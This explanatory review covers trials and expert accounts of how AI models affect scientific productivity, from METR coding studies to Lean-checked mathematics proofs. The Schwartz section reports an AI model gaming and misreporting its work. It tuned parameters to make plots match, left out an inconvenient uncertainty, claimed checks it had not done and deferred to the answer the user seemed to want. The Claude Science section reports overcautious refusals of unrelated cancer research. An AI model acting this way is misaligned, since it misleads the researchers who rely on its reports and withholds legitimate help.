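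METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

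METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because by then many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to join the study. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A developer might have four tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a fifth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Across all five, AI cuts the time from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the fifth task from the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

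Random assignment can't correct this problem, because people choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are assigned. The comparison is still fair for the submitted tasks, but they no longer represent people's work as a whole. The first trial had this problem too, to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large open-ended ones.

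METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and started from an overall speed-up of about 6%. Assumptions chosen to favour a large effect raised the estimate to about 20%. METR calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

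One remedy is to give everyone the same tasks, so that nobody can hold one back. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* registers a trial that did this in July and August 2026 with employees of an Indian IT company. They spent a day on programming tasks with no AI, a weaker model or a choice of stronger ones, and software graded their code with tests they couldn't see. Because the researchers chose the tasks, the results will be weaker evidence about the jobs people choose for themselves.

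### Trials with research tasks

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest measured speed-up on a task that scientists do. The task was to reproduce one of a published paper's results using its code and data. Five people with master's degrees in data science tried this on 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences. Each did five papers by hand and five with a coding agent running GPT-5.4, in random order. When working by hand, they could search the web but not use generative AI.

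Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent (p = 0.002). The true factor was probably higher, because five of the 25 sessions by hand reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work once a person had started it. The participants thought it was most useful for setting up the software environment and running the code, which are tedious and need little scientific judgement.

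The participants were five of the paper's authors. They knew when they had the agent and may have had expectations about the result. Five people are too few to show whether the gain differs between fields. Nadgir and colleagues had no independently verified answers, so they measured how quickly people got a result but could not measure how often it was correct.

There is some reason to worry about correctness. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a large 2025 exercise that compared human teams, human teams with AI help and AI-led teams. The AI-led teams were substantially worse at finding errors in a study's code and data, especially when the code ran properly but handled the data in a way that made no sense. An agent that reproduces a published number by rerunning such code also reproduces the mistake.

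Results from laboratory work are less encouraging, though the main trial tested beginners. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet only or the internet plus the best language models of the time. Participants worked alone on a series of biology procedures in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

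The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to more than two and a half times that rate. The trial is also weak evidence about working biologists, who already know how to use a pipette and would ask a model different questions.

The most relevant trial for scientists working on their own projects is Anthropic's experiment with social scientists and Claude Code. It was still running in May 2026, and no results had appeared by early December. Anthropic plans to look at the content of the work as well as the amount. The experiment may also have METR's problem, since social scientists in the control group can still pay for an agent. If some do, the difference between the groups would understate the effect of agents.

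Because trials are so scarce, one striking study can easily be given too much weight. In late 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper about an AI tool for discovering materials, which a large company had supposedly given to its scientists in random order. The study seemed strong because it combined random assignment with real scientists and commercially important results. Natural Selections' *ChatGPT is Changing the Way We Do Science*, an article from Rockefeller University, repeated its main figures: 1,018 scientists, 39% more patent filings and a doubling of output among the best scientists. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal.

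Outsiders couldn't have checked the paper's data because the company was anonymous. METR has published its data, and so have Nadgir and colleagues. Their studies found smaller effects or used tiny samples, but other people can check the data for mistakes.

### What checking costs

Checking, which 45% of OpenAI's respondents mentioned, reduces the time saved, and so do the errors that slip through. The net time saved on a piece of code is the time saved on drafting, minus the extra time spent checking, minus the expected time lost to a missed error. That expected loss is the chance of missing an error multiplied by the time it would waste.

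Suppose a neuroscientist needs two hours to write an analysis script by hand and 20 minutes to get one from a model, which saves her 100 minutes on drafting. Checking the model's script takes 30 minutes longer than checking her own, because she has to work out what the model did. Her own code can contain hidden errors too, so only the additional risk counts, and that might be 5%. If she would lose two eight-hour days, or 960 minutes, to an error, the expected loss is 48 minutes, which leaves a net saving of 22 minutes.

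The result depends heavily on what the code is for and how well she checks it. All the numbers below are invented for illustration:

| Situation | Saved on drafting | Extra checking | Expected cost of a missed error | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis, checked | 100 min | 30 min | 5% of 960 = 48 min | 22 min |
| Same analysis, unchecked | 100 min | 0 min | 20% of 960 = 192 min | −92 min |
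| Quick plot that she will throw away, unchecked | 100 min | 0 min | 20% of 30 = 6 min | 94 min |
| Analysis, checked, but an error would cost 15 days | 100 min | 30 min | 5% of 7,200 = 360 min | −290 min |

The first row may also help explain why people overestimate their speed-up. Nineteen times out of twenty, nothing goes wrong and she saves 70 minutes. The twentieth time, she loses almost 15 hours, perhaps months later, when she may not connect the loss with the model. If someone asks her how much time AI saves on a script, she will naturally say 70 minutes, although her average saving is 22.

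Trials that time people have the same limitation. In the trials by METR and by Nadgir and colleagues, timing stopped when the task was finished, so an error found a month later would not have counted.

Code may become harder to check as people write less of it themselves, because a scientist who doesn't quite understand her own script is more likely to miss its errors. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* reports a 2026 experiment in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, they typically completed more than twice as much of their task, but their median score on technical questions about the code they had produced fell from 100% to 87.5%.

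At software companies, the time spent checking code has already offset much of the gain from coding agents. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied records from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. After companies introduced agents, their developers produced 30% more lines of code, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. But proposed changes took 49% longer to get through review, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often. The number of software releases did not rise significantly. Companies chose when to introduce agents, so the comparison isn't randomized, but the results fit the idea that review has become a bottleneck. Research groups seldom have anyone to review their code, so they work faster but are more likely to miss errors.

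An agent's work is easiest to check when there is a right answer to compare it with. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects in which OpenAI and several academic groups used agents to modernise research software. In one, an agent rebuilt STAR, a program that finds where short pieces of genetic sequence belong in a genome. The team ran the old and new programs on 10,000 pieces from yeast and got the same result for more than 99.8% of them. Another project combined 15 quality-control tools into one and cut the running time on a large dataset from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes. The agents worked fast on well-defined jobs like these but could not reliably judge whether their results made scientific sense, so much of the researchers' effort moved from writing code to verifying it. A new analysis has no older program to compare it with, so someone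 who knows the subject has to decide whether to believe the result.

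## What do specialists find when they test the models in their own field?

Specialists who test language models in their own fields report similar strengths and weaknesses. The models are fast and have very broad knowledge, but they are poor at judging what matters and state their mistakes as confidently as their correct answers. How much specialists gain depends largely on how quickly they can spot those mistakes, which is easier in some kinds of work than in others.

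### A mathematician's notes, one year apart

Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, has twice assessed in writing how useful the models are for his own research. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2025) divided his uses into helpful and unhelpful ones. A year later, he reviewed them again in a new document with the same title (Pixton, 2026).

| Use | August 2025 | August 2026 |
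|---|---|---|
| Code to explore examples | Helpful | Helpful, and needs no more checking than his own code |
| Formatting and diagrams | Helpful, after some corrections | Helpful; a coding agent can format the slides for a whole talk |
| Literature search | Helpful for finding papers, not for summarising them | Much the same |
| Explaining papers | Unhelpful | Still poor |
| Checking his own statements | Not on the list; conversations about mathematics soon became confused | Good |
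| Proofs | Unhelpful | Not particularly useful, apart from an occasional observation |

Pixton now uses the models fairly often but doubts that they speed up his research by more than about 15%. The main bottleneck is still his understanding of the mathematics, which depends mostly on how long he has spent thinking about it. Coding and searching never took up much of his time, so doing them faster makes little difference.

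The biggest change is in what Pixton calls sanity checking. When he reaches a statement he doesn't fully understand, he writes it out and asks a model whether it has a simple counterexample or a standard proof. A serious answer can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask just before a break. Sometimes writing the question clarifies the problem enough that he no longer needs the answer.

This works because a counterexample is short, and he can see at a glance whether the model has found one. If the reply is a long argument, he has to check it, which may not be worth his time. In 2025 he explained that such checking is slow because any line of a model's proof may be wrong, whereas a human proof usually has a few weak points that a reader can see. One model's proof treated odd and even whole numbers n separately, and in the even case it assumed that n/2 was odd, which is false when n is 4.

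A more recent proof took him several days. He suggested an approach to a model, which produced an argument in four main steps. The first contained a small observation that he had missed. The other three relied on plausible intermediate results with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He tried to repair them, gave up and found a better argument himself. Looking back, he thought he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

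Other mathematicians report much larger gains. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), early adopters did in a day what would once have taken them weeks or months. The kind of problem may partly explain the difference. Pixton is often looking for a good formula or a nice description of some object, and he thinks the models have more trouble with such open-ended tasks than with proving or disproving a fixed statement. His view of the models as problem solvers may also be out of date, since some of the most famous AI proofs came after August 2026.

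### A physics paper that looked right

Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, tried to get a whole research paper out of a model. *Vibe physics* describes the calculation, which he supervised in the last two weeks of December 2025 using Claude Opus 4.5. When electrons collide with positrons, they produce a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes its shape. Theory predicts how often each value should occur. The standard approximations give nonsensical results at a kink in this distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there. He chose a problem that suited a second-year graduate student and that he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step.

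He first asked all the leading models for the complete paper in a single prompt, and they all failed. He then worked with Claude Code under strict rules. He could give it only written instructions and could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on calculations by GPT and Gemini. The three models drew up a plan of 102 tasks. Claude wrote a summary of each task in a separate file, so that it could look up earlier results instead of keeping them all in its working context.

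By the end of the third day, Claude had produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft soon looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the errors behind the mismatch. He had also asked for a plot with an uncertainty band that combined three kinds of uncertainty. Claude left one out because it seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

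The most serious error was in the formula the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first, and he needed hours to confirm it. Once he told Claude which part to derive again, it corrected the formula and redid the calculations. He also had to name the standard checks for a result of this kind. Claude then did each one in about five minutes, whereas a student who didn't know how might have needed two weeks.

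Claude was unreliable at checking its own work. It reported that it had verified steps when it had not, and stopped looking after finding one error. If Schwartz pressed it for long enough, it gave the answer he seemed to want. Having the models check each other caught some mistakes, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. But Schwartz also found terms that Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed, so agreement among the three did not prove that a result was correct.

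The final paper, which went through more than 110 drafts, contains a new theorem that other physicists are using. Schwartz estimated that it would have taken him three to five months without AI, and said that Claude had made him ten times as fast. The paper took two weeks, so his estimate implies a speedup of 6 to 11 times. Ten is near the top of that range and, like most such figures, is an estimate rather than a measurement. The gain also depended on his expertise, because a physicist who could not have derived the formula might have finished sooner but with an incorrect paper.

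### Correct results that met with a shrug

In the summer of 2026, Schwartz began looking for problems that suited Claude instead of pushing it through ones that suited him. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the result, a toolkit for exact calculations called BootLoops. Similar equations appear in very different sciences, so a method from particle physics can also be useful in ecology or genetics.

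NDTV Profit reports 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. The work included a model of how forest trees grow and reproduce, a database of word stress in 6,072 languages, and an analysis of 5.7 billion pairs of human genetic mutations. The genetic analysis found evidence of gene conversion, in which one stretch of DNA overwrites a similar one. In particle physics, the toolkit computed 30 complex integrals, 15 of them for the first time.

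Many of the connections Claude found between fields were correct but unremarkable. An ecologist told Schwartz that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz worked with other experts in the same way to steer the toolkit towards questions people in their fields cared about.

Schwartz admits that he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends to agree with them in others, which is a reason for caution about the 36 manuscripts. In December he at first missed a wrong formula in a calculation he could have done himself, and nobody knows 18 fields that well. He could compare the toolkit's answers with known ones for the 15 integrals that people had computed before, but no similar comparison can show whether ecologists need another model of tree growth.

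His list of failings in October overlaps with the earlier one. Claude still announced success too early and could not be trusted to judge what was interesting. It also misjudged how long tasks would take and did long calculations when it could have built a faster tool. Between the two lists, Anthropic had released several new models, including Fable 5 in June and Opus 5 in July, according to Latent Space's *Claude Code’s Next Era* (2026). These weaknesses evidently persisted in the newer models, though they may have become less common.

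Claude did very well on a problem that another specialist picked in advance. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies with a problem from his former field of theoretical physics. He wanted one that he knew was hard from attempting similar work himself. Within a month, Claude had completed a "nine-loop" calculation in a simplified theory of particles. Each extra loop makes such a calculation more precise and much harder. Because von Hippel set the challenge publicly beforehand, nobody could have selected it afterwards from among many failures. But the problem also suited Claude especially well, since physicists knew in principle how to solve it and the difficulty lay in the amount of computation.

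### Twelve experts and 67 questions about superconductors

Pixton and Schwartz each judged the models alone, but in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, a panel of 12 experts tested six AI systems on high-temperature superconductors. These materials carry electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, and after four decades physicists still disagree about why. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether an AI system could guide a newcomer through the literature on these materials as well as an expert.

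The panel wrote 67 questions about cuprates, a family of copper-based superconductors. ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 answered from their training and the web. The other two systems drew on 1,726 experimental papers that the team had collected from the references in review articles. One was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about documents the user supplies, and the other was a custom system that could also retrieve figures.

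Nine of the experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for balance between competing views, coverage of the known facts, brevity and support from evidence. NotebookLM came first for balance, coverage and evidence, with a statistically significant lead over each of the other five systems. Its lead in brevity was slight. Two experts also graded images, and the custom system beat Perplexity, the only other system that regularly supplied them.

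Guo and colleagues conclude that systems answer better from a selected library than from the open web. The evidence is much stronger for NotebookLM than for the custom system, whose coverage scores did not differ significantly from those of the four web-based systems. NotebookLM also had special instructions to summarise the main competing views. Because the experts graded balance, among other things, part of its lead may have come from the instructions rather than the library.

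All six systems did well on questions with a definite numerical answer but worse when a good answer had to connect several experiments. One question was about the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a kind of phase transition at absolute zero. The experts expected ten types of evidence, but the best answers covered only a few. The systems missed some relevant papers in the library because those papers did not mention quantum critical points by name.

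NotebookLM's answer about how electrons pair up in cuprates contained several confident mistakes. It repeated an early view that later papers in the library had overturned. It also cited neutron scattering as evidence, although that technique does not reveal the property in question and none of the cited papers mentioned the technique. A student would have had little reason to doubt either statement, because the rest of the answer was good.

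The team judged the systems unsuitable for serious scholarly use without an expert's supervision. But it collected the answers in December 2024, and the developers have since replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 several times. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about the systems physicists use now. Repeating the test would require the same scarce experts to grade hundreds of new answers, so evaluations of this quality tend to lag well behind the models.

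A newer study of the same subject is more favourable, although it set an easier task. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) had language models score how strongly each of about 18,000 highly cited papers supported nine proposed explanations of superconductivity. The combined scores largely matched what physicists already knew, such as which experiments support which explanation. Rewording the instructions changed the scores little, while switching to another model changed them more. An error about one paper hardly affects a survey of this size unless thousands of errors lean the same way, but a single error can mislead a student who asks only one question.

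### Biologists and Claude Science

Early users of Claude Science describe a capable assistant that needs supervision. When Anthropic launched it in June 2026, Zubair Jandali, one of the company's managers, said that Claude could now "run the work" of life-science research (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*).

Mackenzie interviewed three specialists for *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*. Stephen Francis of the University of California, San Francisco, studies the genetics of glioma, a type of brain cancer. Claude Science searched obscure databases for evidence that supported his team's genetic findings, then listed possible next analyses, with references. The list very often included his own top three ideas, plus a couple he had not thought of. Some suggestions led nowhere, but the team could rule them out much faster than before.

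Claude Science also refused to answer some questions from Francis's team about herpesviruses and brain tumours because of its safeguards against biological weapons. Francis understood the reason for caution but found the restrictions too tight, since his research is unrelated to biosecurity.

Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute in Seattle used the tool mainly for literature reviews. It produced them far faster than people could, covered many more papers and recorded where each fact came from. It also made occasional mistakes, so his team had to check the reviews carefully. Because it could not open papers behind a paywall, a review could cite many papers and still leave out an important one.

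Automatic checks can catch some of these errors. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* describes a background reviewer that flags incorrect citations and numbers without a traceable source. According to Francis, accuracy improved noticeably after early testers asked for a button that made the system review its own output sceptically. A reviewer of this kind is less likely to detect that a correctly cited paper reports a badly designed experiment, which takes the sort of judgement that Lecoq found lacking.

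*Test Driving Claude Science* (2026) gives another early impression, from a University of Virginia researcher who tried the system on a literature review and a small data project that had been put off for well over a year. The system worked for a couple of hours without help and did not get everything right first time, but the researcher still called it a step change. Even an imperfect first version is a gain for a project that would otherwise have stayed undone. However, the researcher posted this assessment on launch day, and mistakes in an analysis can take much longer to find.

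Some of the enthusiasm for Claude Science came from people who had not used it. In Northeastern Global News' *Researchers say Anthropic’s release of Claude Science will help* (2026), one scientist said he couldn't wait to try it and thought it could speed up his experiments by orders of magnitude. But his colleague Jared Auclair, who works on cell and gene therapy, worried that a general-purpose model could invent facts or miss a nuance in the design of a laboratory test, with real consequences for drug development.

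### Why broad knowledge comes with weak judgement

Most of these complaints concern the models' judgment of what matters rather than their factual accuracy. Pixton finds that when a model explains a paper, it either gives him too many details without indicating which ones matter or shortens the paper until the summary is wrong or meaningless. The superconductivity panel found that the systems could not tell central theories from peripheral ones, and that NotebookLM sometimes went too far in presenting competing views. Schwartz says that the models lack "taste", a sense of which research directions are promising.

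Broad knowledge may make the problem more visible. A model that covers 18 fields can find many true connections between them, but most of them are useless. Researchers learn which ones matter over years in a field, and much of what they learn never appears in print. Importance is also harder to train for than correctness, because software can't check it quickly. Lecoq thinks developers will eventually have to build scientific method into the training data, including the habit of doubting a result.

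Confident mistakes are a separate problem, and how much harm they do depends on the reader. Pixton's rule in 2025 was that models are most useful where their output is easy to verify, so he trusted them with diagrams but not with proofs. By the same rule, they are riskiest for people new to a subject. A doctoral student entering superconductivity has the most to gain from an assistant that covers the whole literature, but is the least likely to notice when it repeats a claim physicists abandoned 20 years ago.

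### How much weight a specialist's verdict can bear

A specialist's report is strong evidence about the quality of the answers the specialist examined. Claude's version of Schwartz's formula was wrong, and discovering the error took someone who could derive the formula. A record of his messages or of the time he took would have shown only a productive two weeks.

Such reports are much weaker evidence about how often the models fail. Suppose a chemist checks 20 answers and finds four serious errors. Even if the 20 were a random sample of all the answers she might have asked for, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. In practice the sample is not random. Pixton asks about points where he is stuck, which are probably harder than average, while Schwartz now looks for problems that suit Claude. People are also more likely to write about a striking success or failure than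 about an ordinary result. The superconductivity panel reduced this problem by asking every system the same set of questions, but it tested only one narrow area of physics.

Many of these specialists had some connection with a developer. Anthropic hosted both of Schwartz's articles and von Hippel's on its website, and launched its science blog with *Vibe physics*. It also gave Francis and Lecoq early access to Claude Science, and has named Lecoq's employer, the Allen Institute, as a founding partner in the life sciences. The superconductivity study had 23 authors, 11 of them affiliated with Google, and a Google product came first, although the blind grading makes favouritism less likely. Pixton, by contrast, published his assessments on his own university web page.

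A company that publishes guest posts about its own model probably affects the choice of stories more than their content. It has little reason to invite a post from a physicist whose project came to nothing. Schwartz's account of the doctored plot and the wrong formula is easier to believe because it appeared on the website of the model's maker. His claim of a tenfold speed-up favors the company, so that claim needs independent support.

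## Have language models produced new scientific results?

In 2025 people could still seriously argue that language models had never discovered anything. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AI, wrote that the models "have never done anything important". He thought they had proved no theorem anyone cared about and made no new connection in any science. Abram Demski, another AI researcher, asked for counterexamples. He had heard of a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. A model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a different setup, which solved the problem. The chemist then searched for the idea but could not find it anywhere.

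Demski admitted that this was a rumour, and the other examples people sent him were also open to doubt. In one, models had helped three mathematicians with a paper by suggesting a conjecture and finding a more elegant proof than theirs. Sceptics replied that the mathematicians had already proved the result. Wyeth said that a proof of any open conjecture would count as an insight, provided nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose.

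One reader thought Demski's question was too easy, since even a random-word generator would eventually produce an insight. The reader proposed asking instead whether a model can, on its own, both produce and recognise scientific insights at least as often as human scientists do. The chemist's story is little evidence either way, because the chemist chose the problem, tried the suggestion and saw that it worked. Another reader wondered why the models had not solved open problems in mathematics, where a proof checker would catch any invalid proof.

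OpenAI's first claim of new results was embarrassingly wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of the company, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Live in the Future recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found published solutions.

Seven months later an unreleased OpenAI model did settle an Erdős problem. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a kind of square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found a better one. Nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, checked and shortened the proof, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Noga Alon of Princeton told OpenAI that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry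 had thought about the problem. The result clearly met Wyeth's standard.

### Two open problems in mathematics

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026. The manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 major problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

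Nobody can read that much mathematics closely, so the companies have translated many of the most important proofs into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. Translation used to be very slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024 with a grant for several years of work. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes how Claude completed the whole project in eleven days in September 2026.

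One of the proofs that OpenAI announced on 26 October settles the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus, as ripples do when they run inwards from the rim of a round bowl and peak at the centre. The peak is brief, so the waves look smoother if you average them over time, and Sogge conjectured how much smoother. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension, and the company published the manuscript so that mathematicians could study and explain the proof.

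The proof also settles two other well-known conjectures, as Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) explains. One grew out of a question Soichi Kakeya asked in 1917 about how small an area a needle needs to turn round in. The area can be as small as you like, but according to the modern conjecture, a set with room for a needle in every direction must still have full dimension, so in ordinary space it can't be as thin as a surface. This conjecture is linked to waves because mathematicians can build a wave out of long, thin beams pointing in different directions. If the beams could overlap more than the needle conjecture allows, the wave would stay focused for too long.

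Mathematicians had worked out these links well before the model proved anything. They had also proved the needle conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. The model supplied a missing proof, which was so valuable because of the theory people had already built.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about shapes with flat sides. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and a path of at most three edges connects any two corners. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that for a shape with n faces in d dimensions, n − d edges are always enough. This works for the cube (6 − 3 = 3), but in 2010 Francisco Santos constructed a shape that needs 1.05 times as many. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that specialists then asked whether some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, would always be enough. They disagreed about the likely answer.

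On 24 November OpenAI published a proof, checked in Lean, that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. The proof shows that in some families of many-sided shapes, the number of edges needed to get from one corner to another can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of sides. This matters to people who use the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under many constraints, because it walks along the edges of such a shape from corner to corner. If even the shortest path is very long, no rule for choosing the next edge can make the walk quick. Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, described AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics, many on questions he had posed or studied.

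This proof shows that a model can contribute a new construction to a hard problem, but not how independently the model worked. According to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI did not disclose the computing time, the model's instructions, or how much its researchers steered the work.

### What did the Yang–Mills proof establish?

Yang–Mills theory dates from 1954 and describes three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists use it with great success, but they rely on approximations. For example, they calculate on a grid of points instead of in continuous space and time, then repeat the calculation on finer grids. Mathematicians wanted proof that an exact theory exists behind the approximations. Few people worked on this because, according to the physics blog 4gravitons (*Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026), most physicists "didn't know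 enough math" and most mathematicians "didn't know enough physics". The problem also looked too difficult to build a career on.

OpenAI's models wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language by 9 September 2026 and finished a Lean version on 16 October, according to the company's announcement, which *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version is about a million lines. OpenAI gave both to five physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, and they accepted the result on 10 November.

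Lean had already checked the logic, so the committee checked whether the theorem in the Lean file was the one OpenAI had announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

This step is much easier for some problems than for others. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Lean's public library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, so two comparison programs could confirm that he had proved exactly that statement. No equivalent statement existed for Yang–Mills theory, so experts had to decide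 what a proof of the theory's existence should include.

They still disagree. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which doesn't meet the official description of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problem without a proof of further properties. For comparison, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains an endless sublist that settles down to some value. But the list 0, 1, 0, 1, ... contains one sublist that settles at 0 and another that settles at 1. Similarly, proving that some sequence of approximations to Yang–Mills theory settles down doesn't show whether a different sequence would lead to a different theory.

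Woit disputes what the theorem should be called, but the proof is valid. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, who wrote the official description, seem less troubled than he is. Jaffe sat on the committee. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, though he doubted that it would change how physicists work. He expects the other half of the prize problem, showing that the theory has no massless particles, to take much longer.

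The committee members also said they did not fully understand the written proof. This hardly matters to a mathematician who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but a physicist who hoped to learn why it is true will have to wait for an explanation.

### Disputes about credit

The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on.

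An earlier dispute was about work in progress. On 8 September OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that an internal system had proved that the standard equations of fluid flow allow the fluid's speed to become infinite at some point. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied this. If he is right, people contributed part of the insight by choosing the method.

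OpenAI says it wants no academic credit for its models' discoveries. For the October results, it asked outside experts to write explanations and make sure earlier researchers received credit. But a panel of mathematics advisers had recommended against choosing reviewers in advance, because this gives a few people early access. The disputes may also make scientists more secretive. In *Getting Access*, Woit reports that a physics workshop in California held sessions for academics only, because participants feared AI companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models.

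### Elliptic curves and the limits of search

A race to find unusual elliptic curves reflects less well on AI mathematics. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians study the solutions where x and y are both fractions. A line through two of these points usually meets the curve at a third, so a few starting points can generate infinitely many others. The curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its infinite families of such points.

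Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies of Harvard found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, then used an internal version of Claude to find a curve of rank at least 30, which entered the record list on 20 August 2026. Three days later they had one of rank at least 31, according to Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026).

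By mid-November people working with AI had searched roughly 10 billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, points out that all the new curves came from a technique Elkies invented in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. The big open question is whether ranks can grow without limit. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, who helped find one of the three curves, thinks answering it would take "some kind of genuine new idea". Butler's colleague Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has such an idea.

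The race shows that setting records doesn't always require much insight. It is weaker evidence that models lack ideas in general, because the Erdős and Hirsch results both needed constructions that specialists had failed to find.

The answer to the stricter question from 2025 is therefore mixed. Models probably now produce new mathematical results faster than any group of people, but there is much less evidence that they can recognise which results are worth having. Lean can check their proofs, but Erdős, Sogge and Hirsch had already chosen the problems, and other mathematicians had spent decades working out why the answers would matter. When Schwartz's toolkit looked for its own connections between fields, experts often found them correct but unremarkable.

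### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Outside mathematics the evidence is much thinner. The best-known early case is Google's Co-Scientist, a system of cooperating agents that proposes and ranks hypotheses. In early 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain virus-like pieces of DNA get into so many species of bacteria. His team's unpublished experiments had already shown that the pieces attach themselves to tails from different viruses. Co-Scientist produced five hypotheses and ranked this one first. The team had not thought of one of the other four and considered it worth investigating.

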